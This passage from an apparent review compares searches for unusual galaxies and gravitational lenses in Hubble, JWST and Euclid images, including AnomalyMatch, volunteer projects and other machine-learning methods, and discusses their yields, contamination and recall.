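### A classifier trained on volunteers' votes

The closest comparison is the 2023 merger search by O'Ryan and colleagues, which produced the cutouts that AnomalyMatch later ranked. They used Zoobot, a neural network already trained on about 250,000 volunteer classifications from Galaxy Zoo. They replaced its last part, which turns visual features into an answer, and trained the new part to separate interacting galaxies from the rest. The new part has 86,209 parameters, compared with about four million in the rest of the network, so training it takes far fewer examples.

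The network used to find interacting galaxies needed a final training set of 16,270 images, nearly 12 times as many as AnomalyMatch's 1,400. The team started with 4,036 interacting galaxies and 4,036 others from past Galaxy Zoo rounds, each with more than 20 votes, or over 160,000 in total. They then ran the network on 500,000 cutouts, corrected its mistakes among the 6,198 that scored 0.75 or more, and trained it again on the enlarged set.

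The network scored 126 million sources. (The paper's acknowledgements give the source list as version 3.1 of the Hubble Source Catalogue.) The team then cut down the results in stages:

| Step | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Keep scores of 0.95 or more | 195,688 |
| Merge entries within 1.5 arcseconds | 54,757 |
| Remove groups of look-alikes | 41,065 |
| Merge entries within 5 arcseconds | 27,720 |
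| Remove remaining mistakes by eye | 21,926 |

To remove look-alikes, the team used the 1,280 numbers that Zoobot uses to describe each image. They compressed these into a two-dimensional map on which similar images lie close together. Chance pairs and star fields gathered along the bottom edge and isolated stars along the top, so the team cut off both edges. This probably removed some real interacting galaxies too.

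O'Ryan then looked at all 27,720 remaining candidates and rejected about a fifth. The 0.95 cutoff had left only about 2% contamination in a test set where half the galaxies were interacting. Interacting galaxies are much rarer in the archive, so false positives made up a much larger share of the candidates above the cutoff.

The published contamination rate of about 3% comes from a final check in which the team reclassified random batches of 500 catalogue entries. The rate mostly measures how consistent the team's judgements were. Two unrelated galaxies that happened to line up and looked like a merger both times would still be in the catalogue, and most of the systems have no redshifts that could show the galaxies are at different distances.

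About 65% of the 21,926 systems had no reference in the three databases the team searched. The team declined to call them discoveries because most were probably faint background galaxies in surveys made for other purposes. Among AnomalyMatch's mergers, 66% had no reference. This similarity makes it less likely that the later literature check counted the 2023 catalogue as a publication, unless the two searches found mostly different mergers.

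While removing mistakes by eye, O'Ryan set aside 546 other objects of interest, including 221 overlapping galaxies, 189 lenses and nine edge-on protoplanetary disks. The team released lists of these objects with the merger catalogue, and 125 of the lenses had no earlier reference. Some of AnomalyMatch's 86 unreferenced lenses may therefore have been on a public list since 2023.

### Volunteers who were looking for asteroids

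*Hubble Asteroid Hunter* (Garvin, Kruk and colleagues, 2022) reported 252 lens candidates from a project set up to find asteroids, which leave trails when they cross Hubble's view during an exposure. Between June 2019 and August 2020, 11,482 volunteers searched 145,396 greyscale frames for these trails, with ten people looking at each frame. The project had no button for marking lenses, but its tutorial showed examples and asked volunteers to use the project's forum to tag any they noticed.

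Volunteers tagged 2,354 frames. Three members of the team, including the volunteer Claude Cornen, reviewed them and found 417 separate candidates. They dropped 165 that astronomers had deliberately pointed Hubble at, which left 252. To find out which were new, they searched databases and wrote to the 96 astronomers who had led the observations. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report contacting observers. This check left 198 new candidates, of which the team graded 45 as A, 74 as B and 79 as C.

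The volunteers reviewed 45,784 observations in about a year because each frame showed tens of objects. The 2,500-year estimate for the Hubble cutouts was based on 40 opinions per cutout. ESA/Hubble's statement that citizen science groups are "no match for extensive archives like Hubble's" is too broad for objects people can spot in a wide frame, though Garvin and colleagues accept that wide frames may cause volunteers to miss more.

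They could not measure how many lenses they missed, but a comparison with an expert search from 2014 suggests they missed many. The experts had looked at galaxies individually in 7 square degrees of Hubble images, about a quarter of the area the volunteers covered, and listed 49 candidates. Only seven of these were also on the volunteers' list. The volunteers' list lacked 12 lenses that the experts considered secure, and the experts' list lacked eight grade A lenses that Hubble had already observed by then.

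The 417 candidates could be used to test AnomalyMatch's recall for lenses. Its catalogue has 78 previously published lensing entries, including cluster arcs and quasars. The volunteers saw images from more cameras and filters, so some of their lenses are not in the cutouts. But for most of the 252, the reddest image was in F814W, so AnomalyMatch probably missed many of them. Nobody appears to have published a match between the two lists.

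According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the asteroid search team also trained a classifier on the volunteers' labels and ran it on the full archive, where it found 2,487 new trails. The scientists confirmed 1,701 of them.

### Asking people what is interesting

Unlike a lens or an asteroid trail, an "interesting" galaxy has no definition. Mantha, Roberts and colleagues studied what volunteers mean by the word in *Through the Citizen Scientists’ Eyes* (2024), using images from the Subaru telescope instead of Hubble. Their project, *Galaxy Zoo: Weird and Wonderful*, showed about 2,000 volunteers grids of 16 images and asked them to click on any galaxies that were "particularly interesting to you". About 15,000 of the 200,000 images were those a neural network had scored as most anomalous, and the rest were a random selection. The team measured how interesting each image was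 by the share of its viewers who clicked on it.

The volunteers were good at ignoring image faults, such as coloured streaks and patches of noise, which the network often scored as highly anomalous. They agreed most about mergers and rings, which are easy to notice, and less about gravitational lenses and arcs. A majority vote would therefore discard many of the rarer objects. Giving double weight to volunteers who had experience with the main Galaxy Zoo project moved some lenses up the list.

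In the controlled test, Gómez and colleagues counted a galaxy as odd only if 90% of volunteers agreed. If those volunteers behaved similarly, the test mostly measured how well AnomalyMatch finds conspicuous oddities, not subtle ones.

### Searches without labels

Shamir (2021), in *Automatic identification of outliers in Hubble Space Telescope galaxy images*, used no labelled examples. His program converts each image into a long list of numbers that describe its edges, textures and brightness, then measures how far each image is from the others. It scores each image by its distance to a more remote neighbour, such as the tenth nearest, so a few similar objects don't affect the score. If it used the nearest neighbour, it would miss two ring galaxies that resemble each other.

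Shamir ran the program on 176,808 objects from CANDELS, a Hubble survey of five small fields, and inspected the 1,100 highest-scoring images, or the top 0.6%. He kept 147 of them (13%), including several possible lenses. O'Ryan kept 88% of the AnomalyMatch entries, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because O'Ryan and Gómez took only the top 0.005% of their images, where precision should be higher.

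*Detecting outliers in astronomical images with deep generative networks* (2020) also scored CANDELS galaxies and found that the largest and most massive ones tended to get high anomaly scores. Such galaxies are unusual in the sample, but astronomers may have no particular reason to study them.

### Ranking images from written instructions

*Identifying Scientifically Interesting Galaxies with Vision-Language Models* (Cheng, Koblischke and Bovy, 2026) describes the most recent search, which needs no labels or training on Hubble images. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model that accepts pictures and text together. They gave it grids of 16 cutouts and instructed it to select the scientifically interesting ones and score them from 1 to 5. Each cutout appeared in ten random grids, so its total score could range from 0 to 50.

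They tested this on 20,000 cutouts made to match the ones AnomalyMatch had searched, including 167 anomalies from its catalogue. The 2,095 highest-scoring images contained 164 (98%) of the 167. Two methods that looked for outliers among Zoobot's descriptions of the images found 85% and 70% of the anomalies in their top 2,000. They also count 77.7 million extended detections in the source catalogue, a third figure alongside the 126 million and 99.6 million.

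The sample made the task easier because it included all 167 anomalies but only about one in 11 of the other images. Cheng and colleagues calculate that with ten times as many ordinary images, the top 2,000 would contain 46% of the anomalies instead of 98%. Scoring all 99.6 million cutouts would also be expensive, costing about $50,000 at $5.05 per 10,000 images, while AnomalyMatch needed only one graphics processor.

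The test can't measure AnomalyMatch's recall directly because the correct answers came from AnomalyMatch. The high-scoring images outside its catalogue are more informative. Of the 138 that scored at least 45, 33 matched the 2023 merger catalogue. Another was SDSS J1205+4910, a gravitational lens described in 2006, which scored the full 50. After removing objects with earlier publications, the team listed 102 new candidates, all still unconfirmed.

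The 33 mergers allow a rough estimate of how many anomalies AnomalyMatch missed. They came from about one eleventh of the ordinary images, so the full pool should contain about 370 such mergers, compared with the 167 objects of every kind that AnomalyMatch found. If all 370 count as anomalies, AnomalyMatch found less than a third of the total. A few of the 33 may be in its catalogue but were not matched because their listed positions differ by more than 3 arcseconds. But the estimate also leaves out every anomaly that scored below 45 or was not in the merger catalogue, so the share it found could well be lower.

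| Search | Images | Labelled training images | Inspected by eye | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Ryan and colleagues | 126 million cutouts | 16,270 | 27,720 candidates | 21,926 interacting systems, 546 other objects |
| Garvin and colleagues | 145,396 wide frames | None | Every frame, by ten people | 252 lens candidates |
| Shamir | 176,808 cutouts | None | 1,100 cutouts | 147 unusual objects |
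| Cheng and colleagues | 20,000 cutouts | None | Top 200, for image faults | 102 new candidates |
| O’Ryan and Gómez | 99.6 million cutouts | 1,400 | 1,339 entries | 1,176 anomalies |

### Was it the first systematic search?

O'Ryan and Gómez claim to have made the first systematic search for anomalies in the archive. This seems right in the sense that no earlier published search appears to have looked for many kinds of odd object at once across so much of the archive. Shamir's search had a similar aim but covered five fields and fewer than 0.2% as many cutouts.

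AnomalyMatch was the first broad search for anomalies on this scale, but 813 of its 1,176 anomalies, about 70%, are mergers or products of gravitational lensing, and other projects had already searched the archive systematically for both. O'Ryan had led one of those projects himself, using nearly the same cutouts. Garvin and colleagues had described theirs as a systematic search of the "entire HST archive" for lenses, and it covered images from two cameras, while AnomalyMatch used one.

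### Why 629 mergers and not 21,926

The 2023 catalogue has 35 times as many mergers as the AnomalyMatch catalogue, almost entirely because the 2023 team started from a longer list of high-scoring cutouts. They took 195,688, which is 39 times as many as the 5,000 that O'Ryan and Gómez took. Both searches found mergers at a similar rate, about 11 per 100 cutouts in 2023 and 13 per 100 with AnomalyMatch.

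Different definitions of a merger may explain some of the rest. Both searches relied on visible disturbance, but the 2023 labels included galaxies that volunteers had judged to have only a "minor disturbance", while AnomalyMatch was trained on 178 mergers that O'Ryan and Gómez had chosen as anomalies. A slightly distorted spiral might therefore qualify for the first catalogue without standing out as an anomaly in the second search.

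These images contain more than 21,926 mergers, because the 0.95 cutoff discarded about half of the interacting galaxies in the 2023 test set. If it discarded the same proportion in the archive, the 629 that AnomalyMatch found are between 1% and 2% of the mergers there.

The other 21,000 or so objects in the 2023 catalogue could be just below 5,000th place in AnomalyMatch's ranking or millions of places lower. O'Ryan and Gómez could find out by looking up the objects' scores.

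In 2023, O'Ryan found 189 lenses among the 27,720 candidates he inspected, or about one in 150. In the AnomalyMatch list, he found 179 lenses and cluster arcs among 1,339 entries, or about one in seven. The higher rate is expected, since AnomalyMatch was trained with 63 labelled lenses, while the 2023 network was trained only to find interacting galaxies.

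## Searching survey telescopes: Euclid and Rubin

O'Ryan and Gómez argue that AnomalyMatch should find even more anomalies in images from survey telescopes, given how many were still unreported in Hubble's well-studied archive. Survey telescopes photograph the sky field by field rather than being pointed at chosen targets, and nobody looks at most of their images.

Gómez and colleagues have in mind Euclid and the telescope at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. ESA launched Euclid, a space telescope, in July 2023 to map the sky beyond the Milky Way until about the start of 2030. Rubin's 8.4-metre telescope is built to photograph the same fields repeatedly over ten years. The table combines galaxy forecasts that Gómez and colleagues cite with survey plans from another paper titled *Euclid*, by Duffy, Hook and colleagues (2026).

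| | Euclid | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Area of sky (square degrees) | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Galaxies expected | 1.5 billion | 20 billion |
| Visits to most fields | 1 | about 800 |
| Filters | 1 visible, 3 near-infrared | 6, from ultraviolet to near-infrared |
| Scoring time at 460 images a second | 38 days | about 500 days |

The last row uses the speed of the Hubble run on the same set-up. Lines and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that Euclid will photograph about 170,000 gravitational lenses alone, more than ten times as many as astronomers knew of before.

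Survey images almost certainly contain many unreported anomalies, but the Hubble results are weaker evidence that AnomalyMatch can find them with a manageable amount of checking. Hubble's targets may have made the search easier, since astronomers often point the telescope at galaxy clusters, where jellyfish galaxies and large lensed arcs occur. An average survey field has fewer clusters, so anomalies probably make up a smaller share of the images, and the same network would then raise more false alarms for each real find.

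### What changes with the telescope

Euclid's visible-light camera has pixels 0.1 arcseconds wide, twice the width of those in the Hubble cutouts, so a thin arc covers fewer pixels. The pixels of its infrared camera are three times as wide as the visible ones. Researchers looking for gravitational lenses in Euclid data therefore took the fine detail from the visible image and only the colour from the infrared images. Even blurry colour could help AnomalyMatch, which searched the Hubble cutouts without any colour information.

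Rubin's images will be less sharp because they are taken through the atmosphere. Lines and colleagues write that many lenses are too small to resolve from the ground. But combining hundreds of exposures should reveal fainter tidal tails, which the Hubble cutouts showed poorly. Rubin should also send out about 10 million alerts a night about objects that have changed. AnomalyMatch looks for odd shapes in single images, so it isn't designed for these alerts.

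Every telescope also has its own image faults. Sreejith and Nichol began with about 378,000 sources from Euclid's first quick release (Q1), which covers a week of observations. They discarded sources that the catalogue marked as doubtful, but ghost reflections, saturated stars, pixel defects and asteroid trails remained. They labelled about 16,000 images, the 5% that an isolation forest ranked as most unusual, and trained a separate classifier to spot faults. With its help, they removed another 43,288 images, 13% of those left.

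Gómez and colleagues say one or two labelled examples of each fault are enough. If so, AnomalyMatch might avoid most of this work, but they have not published a test on Euclid's faults. Faults can also change during a survey. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) describes a build-up of ice that dimmed Euclid's visible-light images early on. The release leaves out about three months of observations from that period.

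A network trained on grey Hubble cutouts would probably need new labels for Euclid. Objects keep their positions on the sky, so if Euclid has photographed one of the Hubble anomalies, astronomers can use the new image as a labelled example. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, expect lenses found by Euclid to help train classifiers for Rubin in the same way, since the two surveys will overlap across at least 7,000 square degrees.

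### Making and scoring the cutouts

Making cutouts of 1.5 billion galaxies is a large job. *Cutana* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for doing it quickly. Astropy, the usual software, handles one source at a time, while Cutana groups sources by the large image, or tile, that contains them and cuts them out in batches. It can also match each cutout's size to its source, so large nearby galaxies need not overflow the frame as they did in the Hubble search.

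Cutana's speed relative to Astropy depends on the job. With one filter and 200,000 sources in eight tiles, Cutana made 2,264 cutouts a second using four parallel processes, compared with about 320 for Astropy on four threads. With four filters and 32,000 sources in 32 tiles, Cutana made 460 a second and Astropy 326. On a single process, Cutana was slower than Astropy in the four-filter test, at 61 cutouts a second against 154, although according to the paper's abstract it was faster in every scenario.

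Gómez and colleagues also write that Cutana could process all 30 million Q1 sources in under four hours, which is consistent with its one-filter speed. At the four-filter speed, the Q1 sources would take 18 hours and 1.5 billion galaxies would take 38 days, the same time needed to score them. Cutana should run faster when each tile contains more sources.

Recent versions of AnomalyMatch use Cutana to work directly from a Euclid catalogue, so the user no longer has to prepare a folder of images. Other astronomers are building similar tools. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) describes a separate cutout service for Q1 whose uses include anomaly detection.

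Euclid's first full data release, DR1, came out on 12 November 2026 with about a billion catalogued objects. The release takes up 1.7 petabytes (1.7 million gigabytes), according to *An overview of the Science Ground Segment architecture and operations* (2026). Few astronomers could download that much, but AnomalyMatch can run on ESA Datalabs, where the data is already available.

Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. O'Ryan and Gómez took the top 0.005% of the Hubble cutouts, and the same share of 1.5 billion would be about 75,000. At two minutes each, one person would need 2,500 hours to classify them, before allowing for duplicates. Keeping the limit at 5,000 would avoid the extra work but miss far more of the anomalies.

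### The JWST search

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a search of Euclid or Rubin images with AnomalyMatch. The closest work is *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam Using AnomalyMatch*. Individual astronomers choose most JWST targets, as they do with Hubble, so the search used only wide JWST surveys, covering 0.74 square degrees.

The team started with 11 known lenses and 400 other images, all from JWST. They trained the model in rounds of 250 iterations with 20,000 unlabelled images and inspected the 1,000 highest-scoring cutouts after each round. The final model scored 614,015 colour cutouts, and the search took only hours on one graphics processor. It produced 58 candidates, which means the team inspected at least 17 cutouts for each one.

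The JWST team counted 37 of the 58 lenses (64%) as new, close to the 61% of Hubble's galaxy-scale lenses that had no publication. But the two figures measure different things, because the JWST team counted a lens as new if no publication had called it a lens, while O'Ryan and Gómez looked for any publication at all. All 58 JWST lenses already had a publication, so none would have counted as unreferenced under the Hubble rule. The JWST fields are also among the most studied in the sky, which makes them a poor test of what a survey of unexplored sky would find.

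The search provides a rough check on recall. The 11 training lenses came from an earlier project in which experts inspected 42,660 sources by eye and listed 419 candidates. AnomalyMatch's list includes only ten of the other 408. Some of these are probably weak candidates, and others may have been missing from the team's images, since only 11 of the project's 17 best lenses were available. Even so, AnomalyMatch probably missed a large share of the 408. The team trained it on the clearest examples and acknowledges that it may have overlooked subtler lenses.

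### Three other programs on Euclid images

Sreejith and Nichol compared three programs that learn from a user's feedback: Astronomaly, its successor Protege, and PineForest. After each label, PineForest adjusts an isolation forest by discarding the trees (sequences of random splits) that are worst at separating the user's anomalies from ordinary objects, and growing new ones. Protege predicts how interesting the user will find each object and how uncertain that prediction is, then recommends a mix of promising and uncertain objects.

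Each program could show the user 100 objects. The targets were variable stars among 430,431 records of changing brightness in one test, and merging or disturbed galaxies among 283,354 Euclid images in the other.

| Program | Variable stars in first 100 | Disturbed galaxies in first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

Protege came first with the stars and last with the galaxies. The results seem to come from one run of each program, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 83 to 19. A program that worked on Hubble images may therefore not work equally well on Euclid's.

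Sreejith and Nichol sensibly left out AnomalyMatch because it works out its own features from the pixels. They gave the three programs they tested the same list of numbers describing each object, so any difference in the results came from how the programs used the feedback. For the galaxies, the list had 41 numbers, some learned by a neural network and some taken from the Euclid catalogue. If AnomalyMatch had done better or worse, nobody could have told whether its features or its use of feedback was responsible. An astronomer choosing a program may not care about the cause, however, and would still benefit from a test that included AnomalyMatch.

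Sreejith then searched the Euclid images on a larger scale, labelling 10,000 of them personally. Protege chose the first 1,800, at which point the laptop began to run out of memory. PineForest took over those labels and chose the other 8,200. This produced 799 unusual objects, or 8% of the images inspected. After both researchers had looked again, the classes they kept add up to 762:

| Class | Objects kept |
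|---|---|
| Merging galaxies and merger remnants | 270 |
| Ring galaxies | 202 |
| Peculiar galaxies | 202 |
| Jellyfish-like galaxies | 52 |
| Gravitational lenses and candidates | 29 |
| Collisional rings | 7 |

Nine of the 29 lens systems were missing from the published Euclid catalogues that the researchers checked, and all nine were among the 17 less certain candidates. Astronomers already knew of all 12 convincing lenses. The second look also moved four objects from rings to lenses and five from lenses to rings, which shows that even a careful person easily confuses the two.

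Specialists had already found about 600 lens candidates in Q1, and this search recovered 19 from their main catalogue. Sreejith and Nichol do not report how many of the 600 were in their sample. If most were, inspecting 10,000 random images would have found about 19 too. But Sreejith and Nichol weren't looking specifically for lenses, and they know of no earlier catalogue devoted to ring galaxies in Q1, which lens searchers had mostly treated as false alarms.

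### How specialists searched Euclid's first data release

Holloway and colleagues describe a much larger search for lenses in DR1. It covered about 2,000 square degrees and narrowed down the objects in several stages.

| Stage | Objects examined |
|---|---|
| Catalogue cut for brightness and shape | about 900 million |
| Scoring by five neural networks | 68 million |
| Yes-or-no votes by volunteers | about 300,000 |
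| Grading by volunteers | 52,000 |
| Grading by experts | about 30,000 |

The team first ran early versions of the networks on 200 square degrees. Experts found 701 "sure" and 544 "probable" lenses among the high-scoring images, and the team retrained most of the networks with these added. In a second trial, on 50 square degrees, the team measured how often each network's high-scoring images were real lenses. They could then compare scores from different networks, which they couldn't do with the raw scores.

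In the full search, the volunteers saw an object if any network, or a combination of the best two, ranked it high enough. They also saw 50,000 randomly chosen objects so that the team could estimate how many lenses the networks had missed.

The team gave more weight to volunteers who did well on images with known answers. Each object began with a probability of 0.0005 of being a lens, and every vote changed the odds:

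new odds = old odds × P(vote | lens) / P(vote | not a lens)

Suppose a volunteer says "lens" for 90% of real lenses and 10% of other objects. A "lens" vote from this person multiplies the odds that the object is a lens by nine. Two such votes raise the probability to about 4%, enough to pass the 1% threshold for the next stage. It would take 13 "lens" votes in a row to send the object straight to the experts. A new volunteer's vote changes nothing, because the calculation assumes that beginners are guessing.

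In all, 6,975 volunteers and 67 experts took part. An average of ten experts graded each final candidate, and the team adjusted for those who were unusually generous or strict.

Lines and colleagues' catalogue lists 6,073 sure lenses, 8,999 probable ones and 9,010 possible ones. The sure and probable lenses alone outnumber those in all previous catalogues combined. If the rest of the survey is equally rich, Euclid should yield more than 100,000 lenses. This is fewer than the forecast of 170,000 because the forecast counts lenses that Euclid should photograph, and people will not recognise all of them.

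Holloway and colleagues estimate that the search found 78% of the sure lenses and 42% of the sure and probable lenses combined. They also give two other figures for sure lenses: 81%, and 73% for the main search area alone. The uncertainty is large because the 50,000 random objects included very few lenses. Sending only the networks' top choices to experts would have found about 21% of the sure and probable lenses, so the volunteers roughly doubled the number found. The search lost the most lenses when volunteers graded candidates, because the team had to set a threshold high enough to keep the experts' workload manageable.

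### Where a general search could add something

For gravitational lenses, the specialised Euclid search is clearly better. It had thousands of real Euclid examples to learn from, several people to judge each candidate, and an estimate of how many lenses it missed. AnomalyMatch's Hubble search had 63 labelled lenses, one person to classify the results, and no such estimate. The Euclid search also weakens the claim that nobody looks at survey images, because specialists had finished searching DR1 for lenses by the time the public could download it.

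AnomalyMatch could be more useful for finding objects that don't have thousands of known examples or 67 experts searching for them. Ring galaxies, jellyfish galaxies and collisional rings are good candidates. Edge-on protoplanetary disks, its original target, are not, because they are found in the Milky Way's star-forming clouds, which Euclid's main survey mostly avoids.

Researchers could also use the new lens catalogue to test how well AnomalyMatch performs on a survey. They could train it on ten of the 6,073 sure lenses, score the same 68 million objects, and count how many of the other sure lenses reach the top of the ranking. At the speed it reached on the Hubble archive, the scoring would take about 41 hours.
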